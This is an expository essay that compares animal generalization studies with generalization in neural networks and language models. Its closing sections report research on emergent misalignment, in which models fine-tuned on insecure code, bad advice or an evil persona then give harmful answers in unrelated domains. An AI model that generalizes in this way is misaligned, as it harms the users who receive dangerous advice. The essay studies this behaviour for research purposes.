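A rising curve isn't proof of a rule, however. Rats that learned to respond to noise at 87 decibels but not at 78 responded even more to louder noise, and rats trained the other way round responded more to quieter noise. Ghirlanda and Enquist, in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, explain this with simple arithmetic. They treat each stimulus as a list of how strongly it activates each receptor in the sense organs. The *overlap* of two stimuli is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and the response to a new stimulus s grows with

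d(s) = s·s₊ − s·s₋

where s₊ and s₋ are the lists for S+ and S−. Suppose that one receptor responds to loudness, with an activation of 0.8 for S+ and 0.6 for S−, and that everything else is the same. For a new noise with activation x, d is then 0.8x − 0.6x = 0.2x, so the loudest noise gets the strongest response. Swap S+ and S−, and the quietest one does. No rule about "louder" or "quieter" comes into it. The formula is a weighted sum of activations, much like what a basic layer of a neural network computes, so a network could extrapolate in the same way without representing a relation at all. Wavelength works differently because a large change in colour activates different receptors, and the overlap with S+ eventually disappears.

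There is also evidence that subjects compare cases with an average of what they have seen. *A step to the left and a jump to the right* had 24 students learn to respond to one duration (S+) and not another (S−), from a series of 11. When S+ was the tenth and S− the eighth, Spence's theory predicted a peak above ten, but the students' responses averaged 9.09, a shift toward S−. The averaging theory says that a subject learns how far S+ lies above or below the average case, and that this average moves when the test includes many shorter durations. It predicted 7.98, a shift in the right direction but too large. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because 9.09 is the average of the whole gradient, not its peak. The test had nine durations below the tenth and only one above it, so stray responses alone would pull the average down.

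### Pigeons that sorted birds from mammals

An experimenter who uses lights and tones knows in advance which features could matter, but pictures have far more features. Cook, Wright and Drachman (2013), in *Categorization of birds, mammals, and chimeras by pigeons*, studied which features five pigeons used to sort drawings of animals. The black-and-white drawings came from nineteenth-century scientific journals and magazines, and many showed the animal in its natural surroundings. The pigeons earned grain for pecking at drawings of birds but not of mammals. They sorted well and mostly kept doing so with new drawings, which is the usual evidence that an animal has learned a category.

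Cook and colleagues then changed the drawings one feature at a time, first with familiar animals and then, in nearly every test, with new ones. The pigeons relied on the animal to sort the drawings. They sorted familiar drawings just as well without the background, but when the animal was removed and the background left, they could hardly sort familiar drawings and could not sort new ones.

The next drawings were chimeras, with a mammal's head on a bird's body or a bird's head on a mammal's body. The pigeons classified each one by its body. The number of legs had little effect, as the pigeons still pecked at birds with four legs and mostly left two-legged mammals alone.

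Cutting the drawn animals into three pieces and shuffling them did not affect how the pigeons sorted familiar drawings. With new drawings, the pigeons could still sort shuffled animals if the pieces stayed close together, but gaps between the pieces disrupted the sorting. (The results for new drawings come from four of the five pigeons, because the fifth pecked very little at any of the new drawings in this test.) The birds were using a property of the body as a whole that did not depend on the order of its parts.

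Cook and colleagues suspected that the pigeons were sorting the drawings by the angle of the body. The birds in the drawings were mostly perched diagonally, at an average of 44 degrees from the horizontal, while the mammals stood closer to level, at 17 degrees. When the animals were rotated by 90 or 135 degrees, the pigeons no longer sorted them. Rotating each animal to the typical angle of the other category also stopped three of the five pigeons from sorting familiar drawings, and all five from sorting new ones.

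They conclude that the pigeons' main cue was the angle of the body. A person sorting these drawings into birds and mammals would not call a cat a bird because it was climbing a tree. The pigeons' category matched the human one on ordinary drawings because of how illustrators happened to pose the animals, so this is a clear case of good performance despite a concept mismatch.

There is better evidence about which features the pigeons ignored than about which they used. If they had sorted the animals by angle alone, they should have treated level birds as mammals and tilted mammals as birds. Instead, they pecked about equally at both. They also didn't peck noticeably more at steeply tilted birds than at less tilted ones, although Cook and colleagues suggest that the angles within each category may have been too similar to show a difference. When the researchers filled the animals in with a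 uniform grey or black, which leaves the angle intact, three of the five pigeons could no longer sort them, so they had evidently learned to rely partly on the texture inside the outline. The pigeons had also memorized details of familiar drawings, which would explain why they could often still sort those after changes that kept them from sorting new drawings.

### Cats with elephant skin

A chimera combines two conflicting cues, so the response to it shows which cue has more influence. Researchers test image classifiers with chimeras that have the shape of one object and the surface texture of another. In the best-known study, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues used a style-transfer program to give, for example, a cat the skin of an elephant. People overwhelmingly called it a cat, while ResNet-50, then a widely used classifier, called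 it an elephant.

The usual score is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture. People scored about 96 per cent and ResNet-50 about 22 per cent. Both recognized ordinary photographs well, in which an animal with a cat's shape also has a cat's fur. Pigeons may also rely on texture, since Lea and Wills cite an experiment in which texture largely explained how pigeons told male from female faces.

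Training could change the network's bias. Geirhos and colleagues trained the same kind of network on pictures with randomly swapped textures, so that only shape predicted the label, and its score rose to about 81 per cent. Edwards and Honig had done much the same with their pigeons when they arranged the pictures so that the background no longer predicted grain.

The early finding no longer describes image models in general. In 2023 Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues reported a score of 87 per cent for a very large network in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2025) tested models that combine an image network with a language model. These models relied on shape more than their image networks did alone, and prompt instructions could shift the balance, more easily towards texture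 than towards shape. A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so these models had both cues available, and the wording of the question affected which one they used. The mix of test pictures had a similar effect on Lee and Livesey's participants.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute even the historical claim. They argue that forcing a choice between conflicting cues is a poor measure of how much a network relies on each. The score leaves out every answer that matches neither cue, so a model that gives 30 shape answers, 10 texture answers and 60 that match neither scores 75 per cent for shape, although it failed to recognize most of the pictures. Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much performance dropped. By this measure, the older networks relied mainly on local shape, meaning small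 pieces of outline, and newer designs and training methods reduced that reliance. Networks for medical images relied more on colour, and networks for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture.

Removing a cue shows whether a network can do the task without it, while putting two cues in conflict shows which one the network follows. Cook and colleagues needed both methods to explain their pigeons' behavior. All these networks are older than the leading models of late 2026, which may rely on different cues.

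Other tests from animal research work on image models. *Investigating Same-Different Concept Understanding in Generative Multimodal Models* took the kind of task in which an animal reports whether two things are the same and applied it to models that make pictures from written descriptions. The models showed some grasp of "same" and "different", but how much depended on whether the objects had to match in texture, colour, rotation or size. Testing only colour could therefore mislead us about how such a model responds to the word "same".

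### Testing a concept of deception

The same method could show what a language model has learned about honesty. In a hypothetical experiment, a trainer fine-tunes a model on 2,000 short stories about people selling used cars. Each story gives the car's history, what the seller knows and wants, and what the seller says. The model has to label the seller's statement "honest" or "deceptive". As in the earlier example from the art trade, every deceptive statement is both false and meant to mislead, and every honest one is neither.

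If all the deceptive stories and none of the honest ones involve crashed cars, the model can get every label right by looking for a crash. The trainer should therefore include some honest stories in which the seller admits to a crash, and some deceptive stories about cars with nothing wrong with them, such as one in which a mechanic invents a fault to get the price down.

The transfer test starts with ordinary lies and truths in new settings, such as job interviews. If the model can't label these, its answers to harder cases mean little. The test then uses two kinds of story that the training left out. In the first, the seller knows that the previous owner crashed the car. When the buyer asks about accidents, the seller replies "I've never had an accident in it", which is true but misleading. In the second, a seller who has never heard about the crash says there wasn't one, which is false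 but sincere.

| True but misleading | False but sincere | What probably controls the label |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | Honest | Intent to mislead |
| Honest | Deceptive | Falsity |
| Deceptive | Deceptive | Either of these, or the buyer ending up with a false belief |
| Honest | Honest | Both of these together, or the seller saying something they believe is false |

Each of the last two patterns fits more than one explanation, because falsity and intent were not the only things that went together in training. For example, every deceived buyer also ended up with a false belief. A story in which the buyer sees through the lie would separate the buyer's false belief from the seller's false statement and intent. A model that calls both sellers honest may have learned something quite close to a human concept. Many people define a lie as saying what you believe to be false, and by that definition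 neither seller has lied. The model's answers count as a mismatch only if the trainer wanted it to detect deception rather than lies.

The model may also give weight to both features. Suppose it computes a score, a·F + b·I − 4, where F is 1 if the statement is false, I is 1 if the seller means to mislead, and each is otherwise 0. The probability that it answers "deceptive" is 1/(1 + exp(−score)). Any weights with a + b = 8 give a score of 4 for the deceptive training stories and −4 for the honest ones, so the model gives the right label a probability of about 98 per cent in both cases. The training results would be identical whether the model put all its weight on falsity, all of it on intent, or 4 on each. With 4 on each, it would answer "deceptive" half the time on both kinds of test story.

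With any such weights, the scores for the two kinds of test story are a − 4 and b − 4, which add up to zero. If one kind gets a confident "deceptive", the other must get an equally confident "honest". So a model that confidently gives both kinds the same label isn't just adding up these two features, and the trainer should look for another feature or for a rule that combines these two. The trainer should also look at individual stories, since an average of 50 per cent could come from answers near 50 per cent on every story or from confident answers that are half "deceptive" and half "honest".

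A language model, unlike most laboratory pigeons, has already been trained on an enormous amount of text that uses the human concept, so the trainer should also test the original model on the same stories. If the original model labels the misleading seller deceptive and the mistaken one honest, and the fine-tuned model does the opposite, then the used-car stories taught it to label sellers by whether their statements are false. If both models give the same answers, the fine-tuning may have taught only the format of the labels.

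To correct a model that labels statements by whether they are false, the trainer can add sincere mistakes labelled "honest" and misleading truths labelled "deceptive". Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour on different tasks, so the trainer should check those as well as the labels. The corrected model also needs a new transfer test that includes other ways to mislead someone truthfully. If all the added examples involve a seller's careful choice of words, the model may learn to label careful wording "deceptive" and still miss the deception when a seller misleads the buyer by saying nothing.

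## Do neural networks have gradients and category boundaries like ours?

Shepard had to infer a pigeon's psychological space from its pecking because he couldn't measure it directly. With a neural network, an experimenter can read the hidden states and calculate the distance between any two inputs. If these distances resemble psychological ones, people's similarity ratings should follow Shepard's law, falling steeply at first and then levelling off as the distance grows.

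In *Evidence for Shepard's Law in the Representational Spaces of Deep Vision Models*, Carstensen, Frankland and Favila (2025) tested Shepard's law on 26 image networks. They used the human ratings of animals, fruits and vegetables that Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues had used to test the law in people, and added photographs of cars, furniture and assorted objects. For each pair of pictures in a set, they calculated the cosine distance between the hidden states in the network's last hidden layer (1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers). They then divided the range of distances into 100 bins, averaged the pairs in each bin, and fitted four curves to the averages.

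In a companion paper on 24 networks, Carstensen, Favila and Frankland, in *Deep Vision Models Follow Shepard's Universal Law of Generalization*, report how much of the variation each curve explains:

| Curve | Variation explained (%) |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 67.9 |
| Exponential | 81.8 |
| Quadratic | 83.6 |
| Gaussian | 85.2 |

Averaging within bins removes most of the scatter, so these figures make the ratings of individual pairs look more predictable than they are. The bend in the curve still looks real, because the quadratic fits could have bent either way and over 80 per cent of them bent in the direction that Shepard's law predicts.

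The Gaussian fits better than the exponential, but that result means less because the curve's shape depends on how one measures distance. For lists of equal magnitude, cosine distance is proportional to the square of ordinary distance, so an exponential in cosine distance is a Gaussian in ordinary distance. Both curves fit better than the straight line with either measure.

The network distances also explained 87.1 per cent of the variation in distances on a map made from the human ratings, again after binning. Pixel-by-pixel differences between the pictures explained only 8 per cent. In one older network, VGG11, the bend appeared reliably only in the last four hidden layers, so the photographs alone don't explain it.

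The networks whose curves came closest to people's included CLIP and OpenCLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. Language may have helped, but these networks also learned from different pictures than the others. Distances between category names, such as "tiger", predicted people's ratings much less well on their own. All the networks had trouble with very similar pairs. For example, they might place two photographs of giraffes further apart than the ratings suggest.

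### Whose gradient is it?

These plots show people's responses against distances measured in the network. Carstensen and colleagues therefore showed that distance in a network predicts how similar two pictures look to a person, but not that the network itself generalizes along that curve. Similarly, a ruler's measurements can predict which lines a person will find similar in length, even though the ruler doesn't generalize.

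*Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (2025) comes closer to Shepard's question because it measured how people extended what they had learned about some abstract figures to others. Generalization again fell nonlinearly with distance in a version of CLIP, but the study still tested how people generalize rather than how CLIP does.

An experimenter has to measure a network's own responses to find its gradient. Rustom, Öğmen and Yazdanbakhsh did this with AlexNet, an early image classifier, in *Object Detection, Recognition, Deep Learning, and the Universal Law of Generalization* (2022). They trained it to sort pictures of animals, some of them camouflaged, into 15 kinds, such as bears and frogs. The last layer has one unit per kind, and a stronger response from the "bear" unit makes the network more likely to classify a picture as a bear. They used the responses of all 15 units to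 place each picture on a three-dimensional map, then plotted the "bear" unit's response to each bear picture against that picture's distance from a central point on the map.

When the researchers used the average position of the pictures as the centre, the plot of response against distance split into two branches, one rising and one falling. They then searched the map for a centre from which the response fell steadily with distance, and the decline from that centre was nearly straight. In a network trained only on clearly visible animals, a straight line explained between 89 and 96 per cent of the variation for the three kinds of animal shown. Camouflaged animals mostly lay further down the same line.

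This doesn't contradict the curves that Carstensen and colleagues found, because they measured human ratings, while Rustom and colleagues measured the activation of a unit in a network. Rustom and colleagues' method also favoured a straight line. They calculated each distance partly from the same activation that they plotted against it, and they chose the centre because it gave a falling plot.

They also measured the response before the network's final step, which turns activations into probabilities. With only two categories, the probability of "bear" is 1/(1 + exp(−a)), where a is the lead of the "bear" unit over the other one. Suppose the lead is 4 at the centre and falls by 2 with each unit of distance:

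| Distance | Lead of the "bear" unit | Probability of "bear" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 98 |
| 1 | 2 | 88 |
| 2 | 0 | 50 |
| 3 | −2 | 12 |
| 4 | −4 | 1.8 |
| 5 | −6 | 0.2 |

The lead falls in a straight line, but the probability starts out nearly flat, drops steeply, and ends in an almost exponential tail. So the same network can have a straight or curved gradient, depending on where the experimenter measures the response. A pigeon's pecks are more like the probabilities, since both describe what the subject ends up doing.

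### Generalizing or telling things apart

A wide gradient lets a system apply what it has learned to many new cases, but it can also make neighbouring cases harder to tell apart. In *Bound by semanticity*, Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2025) calculate how much of one ability a system must give up to gain more of the other.

Their system sees two items and then a third, the probe. In the generalization test, the probe is new, and the system has to choose the item closer to it. In the identification test, the probe is a copy of one of the items, which the system has to choose. In both tests, the system chooses each item with a probability proportional to the item's similarity to the probe.

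The theory assumes that the system measures similarity with limited resolution. In the simplest version, everything within a certain range of the probe is equally similar to it, and everything outside that range is not similar at all. Let b be the share of all cases that lie within range of a typical case.

In the identification test, the copy is always in range. The other item is also in range with probability b, and then the system has to guess. In the generalization test, the system is certain to be right if exactly one item is in range, which has a probability of 2b(1 − b). Otherwise it guesses. The chances of a correct answer are therefore:

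identification = 1 − b/2

generalization = 1/2 + b − b²

| Share of cases in range (b) | Identification (%) | Generalization (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 59 |
| 0.25 | 88 | 69 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 75 |
| 0.75 | 63 | 69 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 |

A wider range improves generalization but harms identification up to b = 0.5, and harms both beyond that. The second formula assumes that every case has the same share of others in range. If some regions are more crowded than others, generalization is worse by the variance of b.

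The trade-off comes from the limited resolution. If similarity fell exponentially and the system could compare even tiny values exactly, a steeper curve would improve both scores, because an item at distance 1 would be exp(k) times as similar to the probe as an item at distance 2, and that ratio grows with the steepness k. The exact figures also depend on the assumption that similarity is all-or-nothing within a range. If similarity instead falls linearly with distance on a circle of cases such as hues, the best generalization score is about 81 per cent instead of 75, at b ≈ 0.62.

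Identification gets worse quickly as the number of items grows. For n items, the chance of success is (1 − (1 − b)ⁿ)/(nb). At b = 0.5, that is 75 per cent for two items and 20 per cent for ten. Nurisso and colleagues suggest that this is why both people and large networks struggle to keep track of many objects at once.

Their tests on real models give the theory mixed support. They fine-tuned an image network on photographs of 200 bird species, training it both to name the species and to place evolutionary relatives close together. As they gave more weight to the second goal, the network generally got better at judging which of two species was more closely related to a third and worse at identification, although at one setting both scores improved. This trade-off is weak evidence for a universal limit, because shifting training from one goal to another could cause it anyway.

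They also gave three small language models the birth years of two people and asked which was born closer to a third year. The models became less reliable as the third year moved away from the other two. But they were still good at finding the person born in a given year from among up to 100 people. The formula predicts 2 per cent for 100 people at b = 0.5. The models' range may have been much narrower than that, or they may have matched the digits of the year, which doesn't require any measure of how far apart two years are.

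Another experiment by Nurisso and colleagues resembles Guttman and Kalish's, since the stimuli were colours and the responses were the model's own. They showed Gemma and Qwen, two models that take both pictures and text, 4 to 12 coloured squares, each labelled with a letter, and then a single target square, and asked for the letter of the square most similar to the target. They then plotted the score each model gave each wrong letter against the difference in hue between that letter's square and the target. Gemma's scores dropped to a constant floor in something like a step, while Qwen's fell more gradually.

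### When a gradient has a step

People's responses to speech can also change abruptly. In 1957 Alvin Liberman and colleagues made artificial syllables that changed evenly from "ba" to "da". American listeners found it easier to tell a "ba" from a "da" than to tell two "ba"s apart, even when the physical difference was the same (recounted in *Categorical Perception*, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal, 2021).

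*Categorical perception* has two signs. As the stimulus changes evenly, the subject's labels switch abruptly, and the subject can tell two stimuli apart more easily when they fall on opposite sides of the switch than when they are equally different but on the same side. An abrupt switch alone isn't enough. Someone told to call any room above 20 °C "warm" may switch labels at exactly 20, but they won't find 19 and 21 easier to tell apart than 24 and 26.

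Even in speech, human categories are less sharp than the classic account suggests. The classic pattern is more reliable for consonants than for vowels, and listeners can sometimes hear differences within a category, according to *Neural Decoding Reveals Concurrent Phonemic and Subphonemic Representations of Speech Across Tasks*. *Moving away from deficiency models* describes an experiment in which people heard words between "beach" and "peach" and clicked on the matching picture. Even when they clicked on the beach, they looked more at the peach if the sound was slightly closer to "peach". A network with perfectly sharp boundaries would therefore be no more humanlike than one with somewhat blurred boundaries.

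### From a 4 to a 9

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal explain why learning categories should stretch a network's internal space at the boundaries. Well inside a category, a small change to the input doesn't affect the right label, so the network can afford to represent it coarsely. Near a boundary, the same change may alter the label. They show that the best internal code minimizes a cost:

cost = ½ ∫ [F_cat(x)/F_code(x)] p(x) dx

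Here p(x) is how common the input x is, F_cat(x) measures how quickly the category probabilities change around x, and F_code(x) measures how strongly the network's activity responds to a small change in x.

For example, suppose two inputs are equally common, F_cat is 9 for the one at the boundary and 1 for the one inside a category, and the network has 10 units of sensitivity to divide between them. Apart from a constant factor, an even split gives a loss of 9/5 + 1/5 = 2. A split of 7.5 to 2.5 gives the lowest possible loss, 9/7.5 + 1/2.5 = 1.6, so the network should be three times as sensitive at the boundary as inside the category.

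To see whether this happens in practice, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal trained a small network on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. They also made a series of images that gradually turned a 4 into a 9, using a second network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. The codes between those of the 4 and the 9 gave plausible handwriting at each step, whereas blending the pixels would have produced one digit on top of the other.

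Before training, neighbouring images in the series were about equally far apart in the network's hidden layers. After training, the distance between neighbours peaked clearly where the network's answer changed from 4 to 9. The peak was more pronounced in the deeper of the two hidden layers. Because the network and the images were otherwise the same, the training must have caused the peak.

Photographs gave a similar result. Another network, trained to tell cats from dogs, processed a loop of images that changed from a dog to a cat, to another cat, to another dog, and back to the first dog. In the last hidden layer, neighbouring images were far apart only where a cat became a dog or a dog became a cat. In the early layers, the largest distance between neighbouring images was where an animal's tongue appeared.

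These networks switch labels abruptly, but the evidence that they also distinguish images better across a category boundary than within a category is indirect. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal measured distances in hidden layers and didn't have the networks classify pairs of images as same or different. They also measured only the networks' boundaries, so an experimenter would have to show people the same images to find out whether a network's concept of a 4 ends where the human one does.

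### Why is ten so far from nine?

The image networks had learned the categories they were tested on. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli (2026) found a similar stretching in language models at the boundary between one-digit and two-digit numbers, which nobody had specifically trained them on.

Cacioli put the numbers from 4 to 20 into sentences such as "Approximately 9 cases were observed" and recorded the hidden states of six models, each with 3.8 to 9.2 billion weights. This gave a table of distances between every pair of numbers at each layer. Cacioli then correlated the table with two predictions, a method called representational similarity analysis. One prediction was that the distance between two numbers is the difference between their logarithms, so that 5 and 10 are as far apart as 10 and 20. The other added a constant to this distance when only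 one of the numbers was below 10.

The prediction with the added constant fitted better in every model, at every layer that Cacioli had chosen for the main analysis. The correlation improved only slightly, by 0.02 to 0.09, but the step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as the average step between other neighbouring numbers. The base version of Llama, which hadn't been trained to follow instructions, showed the same pattern as the version that had.

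At 100, the improvement was between 0.16 and 0.48. This may be partly because the numbers tested there, from 70 to 130, differ much less in proportion than those from 4 to 20. Differences in magnitude would therefore have a smaller effect, and a jump would stand out more.

Cacioli found no improvement from adding a boundary at 15, and little from adding one at 150. For temperatures, adding a boundary between hot and cold at about 22 °C made the fit worse in all six models. Cacioli concludes that a change in how the input is written is enough to warp the hidden states, but that a distinction in meaning alone was not enough. The temperature comparison is not quite fair, because people disagree on where "hot" begins. The temperatures ran from −20 to 100 °C, so the written numbers also changed length elsewhere in the range, which could have hidden a weak effect at 22.

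Most of these models don't show the usual signs of categorical perception. When Cacioli asked them to classify numbers as having one digit or two, Gemma switched sharply at 10 and Qwen at 11 or 12, but the other models didn't switch at all. Four models answered "Which is larger?" correctly at least 99.9 per cent of the time, so they had almost no room to do better on pairs that crossed the boundary. In five of the six models, the winning answer's lead over the other answer was slightly larger for those pairs.

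Cacioli also tested whether the warping affected answers by changing Llama's hidden states along the direction that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers. This changed the winning answer's lead by up to 0.62 in an early layer, but by only 0.02 in a middle layer, where the warping was stronger. A difference inside a network may therefore be easy to detect and still have little influence on what the network does, like the feature of the artificial seeds that the pigeons ignored.

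### Quantity or spelling?

We wouldn't expect a concept of quantity to produce a jump at 10, because ten marbles are only one more than nine, however people write the numbers. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026) describes the usual account of human number sense as a line on which larger numbers lie closer together. People are faster to say which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are far apart, like 1 and 9, and faster with 1 and 2 than with 8 and 9. Neither effect requires a jump where a numeral gains a digit.

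One explanation is that the models compare numbers partly as strings of characters. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models how similar the two numbers were in every pair from 0 to 999. They compared the answers with the difference between the numbers' logarithms and with *edit distance*, the smallest number of characters to insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. The edit distance between 100 and 200 is one, the same as between 100 and 101. The logarithms alone explained 61 per cent of the variation in the answers, edit distance alone 21 per cent, and the two together 73 per cent.

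Telling the models that the numbers were integers reduced the influence of edit distance but didn't remove it. In another test, three of the models judged numbers written in base 4 or base 8, where the same quantities have different digits. Edit distance still mattered, and in base 4 it mattered more than magnitude for two of the models. The models therefore respond partly to how a number is written.

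Edit distance could explain Cacioli's result without any category of two-digit numbers. Any two single-digit numbers are one edit apart, and so are any two numbers from 10 to 19, because they share the 1. Nearly every pair that straddles 10 is two edits apart. Over this range, edit distance makes almost the same prediction as Cacioli's added constant. It also predicts no jump at 15. The two explanations differ at 20:

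| Step | Does the number gain a digit? | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 9 | No | 1 |
| 9 to 10 | Yes | 2 |
| 10 to 11 | No | 1 |
| 19 to 20 | No | 2 |
| 20 to 21 | No | 1 |

Models should also show jumps from 19 to 20 and from 29 to 30 if they compare strings, but not if only the number of digits matters.

The jump might instead come from *tokens*, the chunks that text is split into before a language model processes it. In most of Cacioli's models, 9 is one token and 10 is two. But in Llama both numbers are single tokens and the jump still appears, so tokens can't be the whole explanation. Marjieh and colleagues likewise found string effects among numbers that were all single tokens.

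The way people use numbers may also contribute to the jump. Cacioli notes that round numbers are unusually common in text and serve as landmarks, so 10 and 100 may appear in different kinds of sentence from their neighbours. The controls don't rule out this explanation, because 15 and 150 are less prominent landmarks. If the jump remained when the numbers were spelled out, it would have to come from something other than the numerals, because "nine" and "ten" have no digits to count.

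People are also influenced by a number's digits. *Length is not all that matters* (García-Orza, Gutiérrez-Cordero and colleagues, 2022) mentions the familiar advertisements that cut a price from $1000 to $999. It also cites an experiment in which people learned an unfamiliar way of writing numbers and compared numbers of different lengths faster and more accurately than numbers of the same length. In the paper's own experiments, people took longer to compare 2675 with 398 than 2384 with 107. Both pairs differ by 2277, but in the slower pair the smaller number starts with the larger digit.

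The jump at 10 therefore clearly conflicts with the idea of quantity, but it may not conflict with how people respond to written numbers. A fair comparison would give people and models the same numerals and then test both with numbers in another form, such as pictures of dots.

Whatever its cause, sensitivity to digits can lead a model to wrong answers. Marjieh and colleagues asked models which of two test tubes had a concentration closer to a target. If the target is 331, for example, 357 is closer in quantity, but 231 looks more like it. The models sometimes chose the number that looked more similar. The problem extends beyond the models of early 2025. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) examined 24 models that turn text into lists of numbers so that a computer can compare meanings. For 19 of them, the similarity between two measurements depended more on how the text was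 written than on how close the quantities were.

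## How far does a behaviour taught to a language model spread?

Guttman and Kalish trained pigeons with one colour and then tested them with other colours. The nearest equivalent for a language model is to fine-tune it to behave in a certain way in one domain, such as medical advice, and then measure how often it behaves that way in others, such as cooking or home repairs. If the behaviour spreads to cooking but not to repairs, the model treats medical questions as more like cooking questions than like repair questions, at least for this behaviour.

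Researchers have run many such experiments since 2025, mostly to find out whether fine-tuning makes models unsafe. Most don't compare their work with experiments on animals, so the parallel with generalization gradients is an outside interpretation. Its main weakness is that domains have no scale like wavelength, so nobody can say in advance whether cooking or home repair is further from medicine.

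### What did the insecure code teach?

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to write code with security holes. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then also gave harmful answers to unrelated remarks such as "I am bored". Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*. People tend to see insecure code and harmful advice as separate faults, but the model grouped them together, in the sense that training it on the first also produced the second.

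Training on bad advice has the same effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial or sports advice by asking them questions outside those domains. The models gave misaligned answers 27 per cent of the time after medical or sports training and 35 per cent after financial training.

Betley and colleagues also ran a control that helps to identify the controlling feature. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), most of the broad misalignment disappeared when they presented the insecure code as material for a security course. This changed the apparent reason for writing the code but left the code nearly identical, so the model had learned something closer to "act with bad intent" than to "write insecure code".

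In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared bad intent with mere error by fine-tuning some models on answers in the voice of an evil character and others on incorrect answers. Both sets answered questions about health, careers and car maintenance. The evil answers led to much more misalignment on other questions, while the incorrect ones led to almost none. But Su and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed a clear intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or plainly unethical. This measure is better at detecting the effects of the evil answers than those of the incorrect ones, and a looser measure might have shown that carelessness spreads too.

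A behaviour can also spread further when the training data are more varied. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more domains increased broad misalignment. Pigeons trained on 12 pictures per category likewise did better on new pictures than pigeons trained on only one. A model could learn to give bad answers only to medical questions if all the bad answers in its training data are about medicine, but the subject no longer predicts bad answers when they cover many subjects.

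A taught behaviour spreads unevenly. Zhang and colleagues found that some questions drew far more harmful answers than others from the same model. They could predict between 20 and 50 per cent of this variation from the model's hidden states for each question before fine-tuning. The rest depended partly on the training data, since models trained on different data gave harmful answers to different questions. An overall rate hides these differences, just as averaging a pigeon's pecks over all wavelengths would hide how its response changes with wavelength. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately because two models with the same overall rate may have learned different things.

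### Which differences matter?

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) comes closest to measuring a true gradient. The study fine-tuned a model on misaligned answers for one task in one domain, then tested it on tasks and domains that were less and less similar. Advice about illness and advice about money, for example, share a task but not a domain. Misalignment spread less as either became less similar, but the task mattered more. Much of the misalignment remained when only the domain changed, but it dropped sharply when the task changed, even in a similar domain.

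The model's gradient was therefore shallow across subjects and steep across tasks. If the training task was giving advice, the model learned something closer to "give bad advice" than to "be harmful about medicine". A trainer who tested it only on other tasks would have underestimated how far the behaviour spread.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, drew on the psychology of conditioning to measure preferences between features in systems much simpler than language models. They trained small networks to find an object, such as a red cross, in a maze. Then they put two objects in the maze and recorded which one the network reached first, repeating this for 276 pairs. The networks tended to choose objects that shared the trained object's shape over those that shared its colour.

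Some networks had a second round of training with a different object. If the second object shared a feature with the first, the networks learned less about its new feature. For example, a network trained to find a red cross and then a black cross would learn little about black. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals *blocking*. A rat that already expects a shock after a noise learns little about a light that later accompanies the noise. What a subject learned earlier can therefore affect which feature controls its behaviour. A language model has learned a great deal before anyone fine-tunes it, so we may not be able to tell from the fine-tuning examples alone which feature will control the new behaviour.

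### A straight line between two domains

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) found a regular pattern in how unsafe behaviour spreads. They fine-tuned five models, with 7 to 14 billion weights each, on dangerous medical advice. They varied the learning rate, the amount of data and other settings, so that some of the resulting models rarely gave dangerous answers and others nearly always did. They compared each model's rate of dangerous answers to new medical questions with its rate on questions about do-it-yourself repairs.

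After a transformation called the *probit*, the results from all five models lay close to one straight line, which explained 97 per cent of the variation in the transformed DIY rates (R² = 0.97). Suppose that a model's tendency to answer dangerously varies from answer to answer in a bell curve, and that an answer is dangerous whenever the tendency exceeds a threshold. The probit of a rate is the number of standard deviations by which the average tendency lies above the threshold. A rate of 50 per cent has a probit of 0, 84 per cent has 1, and 98 per cent has about 2, so going from 50 to 84 per cent is as large a step as going from 84 to 98. Psychophysicists use the same transformation to turn the percentage of faint sounds that a listener detects into a measure of sensitivity, though Mukherjee and colleagues took it from research on the accuracy of classifiers.

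The line has the equation

probit(rate outside the training domain) = α + β · probit(rate inside it)

Here α sets the outside rate when the inside rate is 50 per cent, and the slope β is the change in the outside probit for each unit increase in the inside probit.

The slope depended on which layers the researchers trained. From medical advice to DIY, it was 0.63 when they changed only the first three layers and 0.37 when they changed only the last three. The table uses these slopes with an invented α of −0.5 for both:

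| Dangerous medical answers (%) | Dangerous DIY answers, first layers trained (%) | Dangerous DIY answers, last layers trained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 13 | 19 |
| 50 | 31 | 31 |
| 84 | 55 | 45 |
| 98 | 79 | 60 |

A shallower slope limits the spread only once the model has learned the behaviour well. Real results from Mukherjee and colleagues fit this pattern. They paired models trained in the first layers with models trained in the last layers that gave dangerous answers at a similar rate in the training domain. Over 1,450 comparisons in other domains, the typical rate was only 2 percentage points lower for models trained in the last layers. It was 28 points lower where both models gave dangerous answers at least half the time in the training domain.

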